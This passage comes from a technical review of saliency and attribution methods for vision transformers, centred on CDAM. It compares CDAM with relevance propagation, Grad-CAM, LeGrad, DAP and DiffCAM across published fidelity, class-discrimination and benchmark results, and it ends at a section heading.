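Zhao and colleagues developed Grad-ECLIP to explain CLIP's score for the similarity between an image and a text. They first derived the value term with negatives removed, using ordinary softmax weights. They then replaced those weights because CLIP's attention maps were so sparse that they missed important regions. The resulting map highlights a person's hands for the word "holding" and the legs for "standing". They also used the method to compare models. To match a photograph with the word "tench", CLIP relied on the fish's body, while BLIP, another image-text model, relied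 on the fins.

Zhao and colleagues also tried Grad-ECLIP without any attention factor. This leaves $(V_i \cdot u)^+$, which is what Grad-CAM computes at the input of the last attention layer, apart from a constant and the effects of biases and of [CLS] attending to itself. In tests that deleted or inserted pixels, this version did slightly worse than full Grad-ECLIP but better than the other methods, including Grad-CAM applied to the output of the second-to-last layer. Results can therefore depend more on which tokens a method uses than on whether it is called Grad-CAM or Grad-ECLIP.

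Whether softer weights improve an explanation depends on its purpose. If [CLS] gives a patch almost no attention, the patch contributes almost nothing in that layer, so a map with softmax weights correctly leaves it dark, even if it contains good evidence. Softer weights are better for showing where the evidence is, including evidence that the last layer hardly used.

#### LeGrad

LeGrad goes furthest by dropping the attention weight. It scores each token by how fast the logit would rise if the token received more attention, regardless of how much it receives now. Bousselham and colleagues argue that some tokens attract much attention without carrying information about the class, and that multiplying by attention can make them stand out. The gradients for these tokens are close to zero.

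LeGrad also differs in computing a class score at every block. It averages all the block's tokens, applies the classifier to this average and takes the gradient of the score with respect to that block's attention weights. This avoids tracing a gradient from the final logit through all later blocks. The drawback is that the classifier is applied to intermediate tokens, though it may have been trained only on final ones. LeGrad then removes negative gradients, averages over heads and over all attending tokens, and averages the resulting maps across blocks.

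For a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, Bousselham and colleagues tested these choices separately. They erased the least important parts of each image first, so a higher average accuracy is better:

| Version of LeGrad | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| Final class score, negatives kept | 47.8 |
| Final class score, negatives removed | 49.3 |
| Class score at every layer, negatives kept | 52.0 |
| Class score at every layer, negatives removed | 54.5 |

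Using a class score at every layer helped more than removing negative values. Removing them may not help CDAM, because LeGrad removes them before averaging over heads, tokens and layers. In CDAM, setting negative scores to zero at the end would not change the order of the positive patches.

LeGrad did especially well at locating objects. On OpenImagesV7, a collection of photographs with thousands of object types, its overlap score with a ViT-B/16 was 48.4, compared with 5.9 for relevance propagation and 8.8 for rollout. These scores measure whether the map covers the named object, but they don't directly show whether the model relied on the whole object.

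### Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, return to rollout and add the class to every step. Their method, DAP, first computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescales it so that the lowest patch has a value of 0 and the highest a value of 1. These values, along with a fixed 1 for [CLS], form the prior $d$. In each block, DAP multiplies the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ by the priors of both tokens, and then divides each row by its sum:

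$$\hat{T}_{ij} = (A_{ij} + I_{ij})\,d_i d_j, \qquad T_{ij} = \frac{\hat{T}_{ij}}{\sum_k \hat{T}_{ik}}.$$

It multiplies the matrices of all blocks, as rollout does, and uses the [CLS] row as the map.

Jo and colleagues say that multiplying by both priors favours connections between two relevant tokens. But $d_i$ is the same throughout row $i$, so dividing by the row's sum cancels it:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{(A_{ij} + I_{ij})\,d_j}{\sum_k (A_{ik} + I_{ik})\,d_k}.$$

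The paper acknowledges this and reports that using $d_j$ alone gave identical results. The prior's effect therefore depends only on the relevance of the token that sends information.

Under this formula, the final map also depends heavily on Grad-CAM. In the first block's matrix, every entry for patch $j$ as a sender contains $d_j$, so $d_j$ is a factor of that patch's final score. A patch with a prior of 0 therefore scores 0, whatever attention it receives. Grad-CAM normally sets negative scores to zero, so DAP would leave those patches blank.

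#### Measuring class sensitivity

Jo and colleagues compared maps for the predicted class and the class with the second-highest logit. They define class sensitivity as $1 - \rho/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two maps. For identical maps $\rho$ is 1, so the formula would give 0.5. But they report 0.000 for rollout, whose map is the same for every class. The figures therefore imply that they actually used

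$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

On this scale, 0 means identical rankings, 0.5 means unrelated rankings and 1 means exactly opposite rankings. A low score isn't always a fault. If a photograph shows only a dog and the two leading classes are similar breeds, a correct explanation might highlight nearly the same patches for both.

The table gives results for the smallest model, ViT-T, and the larger ViT-B, on 800 ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. Deletion measures the model's confidence as the most important regions disappear, so lower is better. Insertion measures confidence as those regions reappear, so higher is better. The relevance propagation baseline is the 2020 version.

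| Method | ViT-T: class sensitivity | Deletion | Insertion | ViT-B: class sensitivity | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Rollout | 0.000 | 0.187 | 0.533 | 0.000 | 0.397 | 0.654 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.542 | 0.027 | 0.309 | 0.703 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.395 | 0.211 | 0.494 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.748 |
| CDAM | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.468 | 0.303 | 0.484 | 0.745 |
| DAP | 0.386 | 0.200 | 0.510 | 0.259 | 0.249 | 0.755 |

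On ViT-B, DAP improves on rollout and relevance propagation in all three measures. Its class sensitivity of 0.259 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.48 between the two classes' maps, compared with 0.95 for relevance propagation. On ViT-T, DAP responds to the class but does worse than rollout on deletion and insertion. Grad-CAM does worse still on both, so the prior is probably the cause.

CDAM has the highest class sensitivity on both models but the worst deletion scores, so a map that changes with the class doesn't necessarily identify the patches that matter most. On the largest model, ViT-L, CDAM's class sensitivity fell to 0.214, below the 0.355 of both DAP and Grad-CAM.

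#### What the propagation adds

DAP has almost the same class sensitivity as Grad-CAM alone on both ViT-B and ViT-L, so propagating the prior through the attention layers doesn't make the map more specific to the class. It helps in another test, in which Jo and colleagues kept only the top 10 percent of patches and blacked out the rest. On ViT-B, the model retained 63.3 percent of its original confidence with DAP's patches and 57.0 percent with Grad-CAM's.

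Applying the prior once, instead of at every step, achieves most of this gain. When Jo and colleagues multiplied the finished map from ordinary rollout by the prior, the result retained 62.9 percent of the confidence and had a class sensitivity of 0.252. The full method produced more concentrated maps, with 36 percent of the total score in the top tenth of patches, compared with 28 percent for the simpler version.

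According to Jo and colleagues, applying the prior at every step mainly benefits the maps from intermediate layers, which then resemble the final map much more closely. Some resemblance is expected because the same prior shapes all the maps. The size of the effect is also unclear, because for the same model and type of sample they report an alignment of 0.865 in this comparison but 0.103 in their main results.

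Another variant applies the prior only to the receiving token. By the same algebra, the prior should cancel and leave plain rollout, but this variant had a class sensitivity of 0.198. Patches with a prior of exactly 0 may explain the difference. Their rows sum to zero and can't be normalised, so the program may block all information that passes through them.

GMAR, a related method by the same researchers, uses gradients only to weight the attention heads in rollout. Its class sensitivity rounds to 0.000 on all four models. Reweighting the heads evidently provides too weak a class signal, at least when rollout then multiplies the result through all the layers. DAP, relevance propagation and CDAM instead apply the class signal to individual tokens or connections.

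### Models with class-specific attention built in

A different approach is to build a model whose attention is specific to each class, such as Hanna and Borth's network with one [CLS] token per class. The forward pass computes a separate row of attention weights for each class, so producing a class's map requires no gradient. If the model calculates each class score from the corresponding token, the map also shows where that score's information came from, with the usual reservations about attention. Like any attention map, it can't show evidence against a class, since a patch can receive much attention from the "tench" token and still lower the "tench" score.

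The additional tokens also increase computation. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 784 patches, a model with one token per class would process 1,784 tokens instead of 785. If every token attended to every other, each layer would compute about five times as many attention weights. The increase would be smaller for a task with 20 classes.

The main disadvantage of class tokens is that they can't explain an existing classifier that lacks them. Adding them creates a new classifier with its own queries, scores and possibly its own mistakes. Even if the original network stays frozen and only the new tokens are trained, their maps show how the new tokens use the network's features, not why the original classifier head gave "tench" a high logit. Explaining a model already in use requires a method such as CDAM or relevance propagation, which computes its map from the model's own activations and gradients.

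## How well do the maps do in tests?

CDAM and relevance propagation can both explain an existing classifier, so one can compare them by hiding parts of a photograph and checking which map better predicts how the classifier's output changes. In tests by Brocki and colleagues, CDAM and its two variants responded more strongly to the choice of class than any other method. The basic version was less good at finding the pixels that matter most, and it did worse than plain attention on ordinary photographs. No other group appears to have repeated these tests, and most recent benchmarks of transformer explanations leave CDAM out.

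### How the tests work

Brocki and colleagues ran all the tests on one model, the DINO-trained ViT-S/8 with its linear ImageNet head. They used two sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one sampled at random and the other containing only photographs with several labelled objects. Two labels sometimes name the same thing, such as "notebook" and "laptop", so they removed pairs whose names were too similar in meaning.

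#### Blurring pixels in order

The main test measures what Brocki and colleagues call fidelity. It ranks the pixels by their scores and blurs more and more of them, starting with the most important, and records the logit of the chosen class as it goes. It then repeats this on the original photograph, starting with the least important pixels. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the logit falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. It may rise at the start of the second run, when the blur removes evidence against the class.

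Suppose a photograph consists of four equal regions that contribute separately to the "tench" logit: the fish adds 6, the water adds 2, the grass adds nothing and a dog subtracts 2. The logit starts at 6. With a correct map, it changes as follows:

| Regions blurred | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Most important first (fish, water, grass, dog) | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Least important first (dog, grass, water, fish) | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

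Fidelity is the area between the two curves, which is 6.5 here if the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A random order would score 0 on average. An attention map that ranks the fish first, the dog second, the water third and the grass last would score 3.5, because it marks the dog as important but doesn't show that the dog counts against "tench".

The published areas reach the hundreds. Their size depends on the units of the axes, so only comparisons between methods on the same photographs are meaningful.

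#### Blurring random boxes

The second test places a square box at random on the image, adds up the map's scores inside it, blurs that part of the image and records the change in the logit. After 100 boxes of the same size, the program calculates the correlation between the sums and the changes. It repeats this for a range of box sizes, and the area under the curve of correlation against box size is the box sensitivity.

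Brocki and colleagues adapted this test from an older one that blurs randomly scattered pixels. That test gave correlations below 0.1 for every method, probably because the pixels left in place still showed the object. A box can cover a whole patch or object.

#### Using the wrong class

To measure class discrimination, the researchers repeated both tests on the photographs with several objects, but used the map for the wrong class. For example, they blurred pixels in the order given by the "golden retriever" map and recorded the "tench" logit. Class discrimination is the fidelity of the correct class's map minus the fidelity of the wrong class's map.

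In the four-region example, a "golden retriever" map might rank the regions in the opposite order to the "tench" map. Its fidelity for "tench" would then be −6.5, and class discrimination would be 6.5 − (−6.5) = 13. The attention map's fidelity is 3.5 both times, so its class discrimination is 0.

#### Counting small scores

The last test measures compactness, the share of scores in a map that are below 5 percent of the highest score. Brocki and colleagues prefer the more compact map when two methods are equally correct and equally sensitive to the class.

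### Results on ordinary photographs

Relevance propagation had the highest fidelity on the random sample. The table also includes partial LRP, an earlier method that passes relevance backwards from the output:

| Method | Area, most important first (lower is better) | Area, least important first (higher is better) | Fidelity | Box sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Relevance propagation | 475 | 1,432 | 957 | 12.7 |
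| Smooth CDAM | 591 | 1,482 | 890 | 11.9 |
| Attention map | 580 | 1,352 | 771 | 9.1 |
| Integrated CDAM | 696 | 1,459 | 753 | 12.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 515 | 1,249 | 733 | 9.0 |
| Partial LRP | 654 | 1,329 | 674 | 8.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 411 | 1,055 | 644 | 8.3 |
| CDAM | 801 | 1,423 | 623 | 11.3 |
| Input × gradient | 470 | 935 | 465 | 3.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 796 | 786 | −10 | 0.2 |

Basic CDAM came eighth out of ten on fidelity, well below the attention map it rescales. Many ImageNet photographs show one main object, which a DINO attention map already outlines well, so adding class information helps less.

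CDAM's low fidelity comes from identifying the most important pixels poorly. It did nearly as well as relevance propagation when the test removed the least important pixels first, but it had the worst result of all ten methods when the test removed the most important ones first.

Comparing SmoothGrad's result of 796 with CDAM's 801 isn't quite fair, because SmoothGrad scores single pixels. Blurring them affects scattered points all over the photograph, which seems to damage the whole picture whether the most or least important pixels are blurred first. Brocki and colleagues warn that a good result with the most important pixels first can come from such artefacts, so they prefer the difference between the two areas. Attention, Grad-CAM and relevance propagation score whole patches, as CDAM does, and all three did much better than CDAM when the most important pixels were blurred first.

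CDAM showed the same weakness in the comparison by Jo and colleagues, where its deletion scores were poor. That comparison used different models and photographs, so the problem is probably not specific to ViT-S/8.

One likely cause is that CDAM relies on the gradient at a single point. Averaging the gradient along a path from zero lowered the area from 801 to 696, and averaging over noisy copies (Smooth CDAM) lowered it to 591. Tuning the noise level helped Smooth CDAM somewhat, but the researchers tuned SmoothGrad the same way, and it still did no better than a random order.

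The methods rank differently on box sensitivity. Integrated CDAM came first, and basic CDAM scored 11.3, above the attention map's 9.1. Fidelity depends only on the order of the scores, while box sensitivity also depends on their sizes, so the sizes of CDAM's scores may be more informative than their exact order at the top. Integrated CDAM may do well because its scores come closer to adding up to a real change in the logit.

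The maps from Integrated CDAM and basic CDAM look the same for most photographs, although their fidelity differs by 130, so one can't judge fidelity by eye.

### Results with several objects

CDAM does better in comparison when a photograph contains several objects. The wrong-class column follows from the other two:

| Method | Fidelity, right class | Fidelity, wrong class | Class discrimination |
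|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Integrated CDAM | 669 | −39 | 708 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Input × gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Relevance propagation | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |

Smooth CDAM has the highest fidelity for the right class. Basic CDAM is slightly behind relevance propagation and Grad-CAM, but a gap of 11 is too small to rank them firmly. On box sensitivity, Integrated CDAM scores highest at 13.0, followed by Smooth CDAM at 12.4.

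The change from the random sample is more informative than the ranking. The attention map's fidelity fell from 771 to 393 and that of relevance propagation from 957 to 643, while basic CDAM's stayed almost the same, at 623 and 632. The two sets contain different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the explanation that attention works well when there is only one object to find. When there are two, a map that highlights both leads the test to blur the wrong one half the time.

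Brocki and colleagues write that the three versions of CDAM "clearly outperform other methods" on class discrimination, and they name integrated gradients, with 540, as the next best. But Grad-CAM scored 681 in their results, only 27 less than Integrated CDAM. An earlier draft compared CDAM with six other methods and didn't include Grad-CAM, so the researchers may have added its results later without updating the text. All three versions score much higher than relevance propagation, but only Smooth CDAM beats Grad-CAM by more than a modest margin.

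### What class discrimination measures

Subtracting one fidelity from the other can give a method a high result either because its map for the right class is accurate or because its map for the wrong class is misleading. Smooth CDAM leads because its right-class maps are accurate, and its wrong-class fidelity is close to 0. Basic CDAM is less accurate but gains 107 points because its wrong-class maps partly reverse the correct order.

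Such a reversal makes sense if the dog really counts against "tench". It also appeared in the box test, where CDAM's scores for the wrong class became negatively correlated with changes in the logit. But a more negative correlation isn't always better. In a photograph of a burger and a hot dog, the bread might be evidence for both classes. A perfect "hot dog" map would then have some positive fidelity for "burger", and a method that reversed the order completely would be wrong.

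Relevance propagation's maps for the wrong class had a fidelity of 350, which is 54 percent of the fidelity of its maps for the right class. Evidence shared by the two classes can't account for much of this, because Smooth CDAM explained the right class better on the same photographs and its wrong-class maps had almost no fidelity.

Input × gradient shows why both columns matter. Its maps for the burger and the hot dog looked almost the same, probably because they consist of fine speckles and it is hard to see which ones change sign. Yet its wrong-class fidelity was only 6, so switching the class removed almost all the useful information from the ranking. The method is sensitive to the class but inaccurate. Relevance propagation's maps look more selective, but they lose only about half their fidelity when the class is switched.

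The test also covers only easy distinctions. Removing pairs of labels with similar names was necessary to avoid counting one object twice, but it may also have removed pairs such as two breeds of dog. The results show that CDAM can separate clearly different objects, but they provide little evidence about whether it can show why a network chose one breed over another.

### The tests don't check the zero point

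CDAM's colours depend on whether a score is above or below zero, but neither fidelity nor box sensitivity tests where zero should be. Adding 2 to every score in a map would change neither result. Fidelity would stay the same because the order of the pixels would. Box sensitivity would stay the same because the sum in every box of a given size would rise by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation.

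In the earlier example with three patches, CDAM's scores for "cat" were 2.60 for the cat, −1.38 for the dog and 0.03 for the wall. Adding 2 to each would make them 4.60, 0.62 and 2.03. The dog patch would turn from blue to orange, but the map's results on both tests would be the same. Good results therefore show that patches with low scores support the class less than others do, but not that blue patches are evidence against it.

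The run that blurs the least important pixels first could provide better evidence about the negative scores. If they are right, the logit should rise until the blur reaches the first pixel with a positive score, then start to fall. An average over 1,000 photographs can't show this, because each photograph has a different share of negative scores. One would have to mark the turning point in each photograph separately.

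### The trouble with compactness

CDAM, Integrated CDAM and input × gradient produced the most compact maps, with 88 percent of scores below the threshold. The figure was 84 percent for integrated gradients, 80 percent for SmoothGrad and 48 percent for relevance propagation.

As Brocki and colleagues describe the measure, even a strongly negative score counts as small, which favours methods that produce negative scores. Relevance propagation does not benefit from this, because its scores are never negative.

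This advantage is large enough that a map containing no information would score better on compactness than relevance propagation. If one filled a 28 by 28 map with noise from a normal distribution centred on zero, half the scores would be negative and a few more would fall between zero and the threshold, so the map would be about 56 percent compact on average.

The threshold also depends on the highest score alone. If one patch has an extreme value, nearly all the others can fall below 5 percent of it, which makes the map look compact.

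Both problems are simple to fix by comparing the absolute value of each score with the threshold and using a high percentile instead of the maximum. The researchers' program may already use absolute values, but the official code page, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM)*, describes only a demonstration notebook and a training script, with no code for the tests. CDAM's maps are probably sparse, since patches with almost no attention get scores close to zero, but the 88 percent figure is a poor measure of how sparse they are.

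Compactness also doesn't indicate how accurate a map is. Input × gradient was as compact as CDAM but much less faithful, while relevance propagation was the least compact method and the most faithful on ordinary photographs. Brocki and colleagues conclude that the two properties are independent.

### Removing one token at a time

The token ablation test in the 2023 version of the paper is more direct. The correlation between a token's score and the effect of removing the token was 0.44 for CDAM and 0.34 for relevance propagation.

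This supports CDAM only moderately, since a correlation of 0.44 means that a linear fit to CDAM's scores would explain about 19 percent of the variation in the effects. Some mismatch is inevitable because removing a token before the first block affects the other tokens in every block, while CDAM measures only the last block. The neighbouring patches can also replace much of the missing information. Relevance propagation has a further disadvantage here because it can't represent a token whose removal raises the output.

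The same comparison helps to explain the fidelity results. Relevance propagation's scores had a correlation of 0.75 with plain attention, against 0.12 for CDAM. Staying close to attention helps when attention has found the only object in the photograph and hurts when there is another one. CDAM differs much more from attention, which makes it more specific to the class but also leaves more room for error in the ranking.

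### Have other researchers tested CDAM?

Nobody appears to have independently replicated these results. Brocki and colleagues also produced CDAM maps for other vision transformers, including DeiT and DINOv2, but showed them as examples without repeating the fidelity tests. The main outside evidence is the comparison by Jo and colleagues, who measured how much the maps change with the class but didn't check whether a map for the wrong object loses its fidelity.

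Su and Luo (2026) provide indirect evidence in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. They don't test CDAM, though they criticise it for using only the final block. Their own method, BiCAM, multiplies attention by how strongly a token's value supports the class, keeps negative results and adds up the results from several blocks. With only the last block, BiCAM would compute something close to CDAM's value term, but with attention weights that Su and Luo deliberately make more even.

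They tried exactly this on PASCAL VOC 2012 with a ViT-B/16. Faithfulness here is again the gap between removing the least and the most important patches first, with zeros in place of blur. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the map and the labelled object:

| Blocks used | Faithfulness | Overlap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last 1 | 0.350 | 0.149 |
| Last 4 | 0.457 | 0.209 |
| Last 8 | 0.463 | 0.370 |
| All 12 | 0.475 | 0.284 |

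Using only the last block gave the worst result on both measures. Like the SkipPLUS results, this suggests that CDAM loses information by stopping at the last block. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the single-block version lacks CDAM's competition term. Most of the gain in faithfulness came from adding the first three extra blocks, so a version of CDAM that covered the last four blocks might be a reasonable compromise.

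Su and Luo also found that class-specific methods have a larger advantage in photographs with more than one class. On ImageNet, attention rollout had a faithfulness of 0.269, compared with 0.340 for the 2020 version of relevance propagation and 0.382 for BiCAM. On VOC photographs with two classes, rollout fell to 0.148, while the other two rose to 0.403 and 0.463. Brocki and colleagues found a similar drop in the attention map's fidelity, using a different model and different photographs.

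They also compared the negative parts of BiCAM's maps with the outlines of the other objects in each photograph. The overlap was 0.259 on VOC but only 0.114 on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. Negative regions therefore fall partly on other objects, but much of a negative region can lie elsewhere. The test measures only location, so it doesn't show that the other objects lowered the logit.

### What recent benchmarks show

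Several benchmarks from 2026 compare explanations for vision transformers. They do not include CDAM, but they are useful for judging the tests that CDAM has passed or failed.

#### The replacement changes the ranking

Buratti and colleagues tested GradSkip and ten other methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, removing pixels by replacing them with the mean colour, black or random values. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so higher is better. On ViT-Base, GradSkip came first with all three replacements, scoring 0.44 or 0.45.

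The order of other methods changed with the replacement used. With the mean colour, Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.37 and ViT-CX, which hides parts of the image and observes the effect, scored 0.28. With random values, ViT-CX scored higher, at 0.35 to Finer-CAM's 0.31. Brocki and colleagues used only one replacement, a strong blur, so CDAM's position might also change with a different one.

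A method's settings also affect its score. GradSkip ignores attention heads whose gradient signal is below a quarter of the strongest head's. Without this threshold, its score with the mean colour would have been 0.37 instead of 0.45, behind two of its competitors. Buratti and colleagues compared the settings on photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test photographs. They tuned the other methods too, but inventors usually know best how to tune their own method, so independent tests of CDAM would be useful.

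#### Different measures have different winners

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) tested 11 methods on a convolutional network, a ViT-Base and the image half of CLIP, using 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical collections. On ViT-Base with ImageNet, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score, 0.525, while Guided IG, a variant of integrated gradients, scored 0.390. On deletion, where lower is better, Guided IG had the best score, 0.068, and Grad-CAM scored 0.138.

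Grad-CAM tied for first place with a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad when ranks were averaged over six measures. But in the ImageNet results, two of the six measures match each other for every method, so the average counts the same result twice. Scores also vary widely between photographs. Most insertion scores have a standard deviation between 0.15 and 0.19, which is larger than the gap between many of the methods.

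SmoothGrad's insertion score of 0.406 was much better than the plain gradient's 0.257, but in Brocki and colleagues' tests SmoothGrad was no better than chance. The models differ in training and patch size, and the programs may treat the signs of gradients differently, so the two studies may not have tested the same thing even though both call it SmoothGrad.

#### Results from one architecture may not carry over

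*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods on eight networks, using the same data and settings throughout. The networks include a convolutional one, standard vision transformers and newer designs that restrict attention to small windows or replace softmax with a simpler formula. The comparison covers faithfulness, location, stability under small changes to the image, concentration and running time.

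Rankings of the methods on convolutional networks didn't reliably hold for transformers. On convolutional networks and most transformers, Grad-CAM and a variant of it did best at placing their highest score inside a box around the object. When Nishankar and colleagues used exact outlines instead, they found that much of this success came from the boxes, which often cover so much of an ImageNet photograph that even an imprecise map can hit them. Attention rollout gave the most consistent maps under small changes but located objects badly, so stability alone doesn't indicate a good explanation.

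Rollout worked on only one of the seven transformers, the standard ViT-B/16, because the others don't provide the [CLS] attention it needs. CDAM as published would often have the same limitation.

#### Weak correlations

*FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with five others on five collections of photographs, including flowers, dogs and indoor scenes. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, hides random groups of features and compares the sum of their scores with the change in the output. This measure is closely related to the test with scattered pixels that Brocki and colleagues abandoned.

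FocusViT had the highest correlation on all five collections, but on the flower collection its correlation was 0.035, compared with 0.032 for a form of relevance propagation and 0.029 for Grad-CAM. Its best result was 0.156, and no other method reached 0.05 on any collection. These values are so close to zero that ranking first is weak evidence that a method's maps describe what the model does.

Nishankar and colleagues likewise found that faithfulness correlation hardly separates the methods. This supports Brocki and colleagues' decision to use boxes, which remove enough of an object to have a measurable effect. Nobody seems to have checked whether Brocki and colleagues' box test ranks the methods the same way on other models.

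#### Do the measures agree with one another?

Measures of faithfulness that capture the same property should rank the methods in a similar order. Stassin, Corduant and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers*, calculated rank correlations between measures on a ViT-Base and found little or no agreement, even among measures meant to capture the same quality. The faithfulness measures also did not distinguish well between methods, while measures of complexity, which are related to compactness, separated them more clearly.

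Stassin and colleagues therefore advise against averaging such measures into one score. On the same 1,000 random photographs, for example, basic CDAM ranks below the attention map on fidelity but above it on box sensitivity, though both measures are supposed to assess correctness. An average would hide the useful finding that CDAM's scores predict the effect of blurring a region better than attention does, while attention is the better guide to which pixels to blur first.

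## Can the map explain something other than a class?

CDAM can explain any number, such as a class logit, that a network computes smoothly from the final [CLS] state. Brocki and colleagues also use it to show which patches make an image resemble a chosen set of example images, and which patches raise a predicted medical rating. Their evidence for these two uses is selected pictures, because their numerical tests covered only the class logits of ImageNet photographs.

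### Replacing the class logit

CDAM can explain a different number $g$ if $g$ replaces the class logit $f_c$ in its formula. The forward pass stays the same, and the backward pass starts from $g$. The attention weight is still a factor of every patch's score, and the competition term remains, because both come from the attention layer, not the choice of target.

The target could be the difference between two logits, the similarity between two images, or a quantity that the model predicts. LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP do something similar in image-text models, using the image's similarity to a text as the target. The target has to respond to small changes in the tokens. The predicted label stays the same until another class scores higher, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the map would be blank.

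The meaning of the colours also depends on the target. An orange patch raises $g$, so it makes the image more similar to the examples if $g$ measures similarity and less similar if $g$ measures distance.

### Concepts defined by example images

To define a concept, the user collects $n$ images that share it. The network processes each one, and the program averages their final [CLS] states into a concept vector $v$. The target is the dot product of this vector with the final state $y$ of the image under study:

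$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} y^{(k)}, \qquad g = v \cdot y.$$

This needs no classifier head, so it works on a model such as DINO that was trained without class labels. Brocki and colleagues mention cosine similarity and Euclidean distance as alternatives to the dot product.

The formula for $g$ matches that of a linear head, $f_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c$, except that the concept vector replaces the learned weights and there is no constant. The constant doesn't affect the gradient, so a concept map is the map of a class whose weights are an average of examples. Because the score is linear in $v$, the map is also the average of the $n$ maps produced by using each example image alone as the target. With ten examples, one badly chosen image contributes about a tenth of the map.

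Averaged weights and learned weights can behave differently. Suppose all 30 images of hammers show a metal head and 24 of them show a wooden handle. If one component of the [CLS] state recorded metal heads and another recorded wooden handles, each as 1 or 0, the concept vector would contain the values 1 and 0.8. A wooden handle on a screwdriver would then raise the similarity to "hammer". A classifier trained to tell hammers from screwdrivers would probably give the handle less weight, because handles don't separate the two.

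The average also includes whatever the [CLS] states of all photographs have in common. If $m$ is the average state of many unrelated images, the map for $v$ is the sum of a map for $m$, which is the same for every concept, and a map for $v - m$. Subtracting $m$ from the concept vector would remove the shared map, but Brocki and colleagues use the plain average.

### Hammers, stripes and an elephant's trunk

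Brocki and colleagues made most of their concept vectors from 30 random images of one ImageNet class. In a photograph of several tools, the map for "hammer" is orange mainly on the hammer, but also on the wooden handles of the screwdrivers and on the socket attached to a ratchet, which looks somewhat like a hammer's head. Unrelated tools are blue. The researchers conclude that the 30 images share something more specific and complex than the name of their class, which is consistent with the concept vector being an average over those images.

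Parts of the elephant's trunk are blue for the elephant concept and orange for the zebra concept, which is more convincing than a single orange patch would be. The part of the map that all concepts share can't cause this change of sign, so it must come from a difference between the two concept vectors. The cause may be that the trunk's wrinkles look like stripes, but it could also be something else, because images of zebras differ from images of elephants in many other ways. One could test the wrinkle explanation by smoothing out the wrinkles in the photograph and checking whether the similarity to "zebra" falls.

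They also defined two concepts that are not ImageNet classes, each from 10 images. The first set shows only stripes, and its map highlights a zebra's body but not a cheetah's. The second set shows the tails of various animals, and its map tends to highlight the cheetah's tail. Many of the tail images also include hindquarters and legs, so this concept's vector probably represents more than tails.

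These examples show that the maps can pick out sensible regions, but not how often they do. Researchers who choose both the concepts and the photographs can easily select the cases that work best, even without meaning to. A sensible-looking map could also come from attention alone, since a patch with almost no attention gets a score near zero whatever the target.

A stronger test would repeat the fidelity measurement with $g$ in place of the logit, blurring patches in the order of their scores and recording the similarity. It could also check that each map resembles maps from other random sets of 30 hammers and differs from maps made with 30 unrelated images. The official code page, *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps (CDAM)*, describes the method as suitable for arbitrary concepts defined by "a few sample images", but nobody appears to have measured how many images it takes to define a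 concept reliably.

### Explaining a difference instead of a similarity

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, also use a group of reference images, but their map shows what sets an image apart from the group. Their example is a language test that students pass or fail. If writing is the harder skill, a classifier will be more sensitive to writing scores, and its gradient will attribute any failure to writing. But if a student writes as well as those who passed and reads much worse, comparing the student with that group shows that the student failed because of reading.

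DiffCAM first averages the features of the image over all positions, which gives a vector $z$. It does the same for each reference image and computes the group's mean $\mu$ and a matrix $C$ that describes how much the group varies. The weight of each feature, and the score of position $i$ with features $a_i$, are

$$w = C^{-1}(z - \mu), \qquad M_i = w \cdot a_i.$$

Li and colleagues derive $w$ as the direction in which the image is furthest from the group's mean relative to the variation within the group. Suppose an image differs from the mean by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another, and the two features vary independently, with diagonal entries of 4 and 0.25 in $C$. The weights are 2 / 4 = 0.5 and 1 / 0.25 = 4. The second feature gets eight times the weight, despite the smaller difference, because the reference images vary much less on it. The program adds a small constant to the diagonal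 of $C$ so that it can invert the matrix reliably.

The choice of reference group determines what the map explains. With all other classes as the reference, it shows what makes a handwritten 7 look like a 7. With one other class, it shows what distinguishes a 9 from a 0. The group can also be the image's own class. When Li and colleagues compared zeros that a model had misread, mostly as sixes, with ordinary zeros, the maps highlighted broken loops and extra strokes.

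Concept-based CDAM could also show differences if its target were the difference between two concept vectors. The result would still depend on how the last block uses each token. DiffCAM needs neither a gradient nor a prediction, so it can use the patch tokens that leave the last block, where CDAM's gradient would be zero. But its weights don't account for attention or any particular classifier head. DiffCAM describes how an image's features differ from those of other images, which may not be the difference that decided the prediction.

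DiffCAM has more numerical evidence than concept-based CDAM, but that evidence comes from convolutional networks. On chest X-rays with boxes around possible pneumonia, DiffCAM scored 0.492 for locating the marked areas, where 1 is perfect, and Grad-CAM scored 0.467. On a harder set with outlines of collapsed lungs, DiffCAM scored 0.093 and Grad-CAM scored 0.076. For a DINO vision transformer, Li and colleagues show only example maps.

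### Malignancy and biomarkers in lung scans

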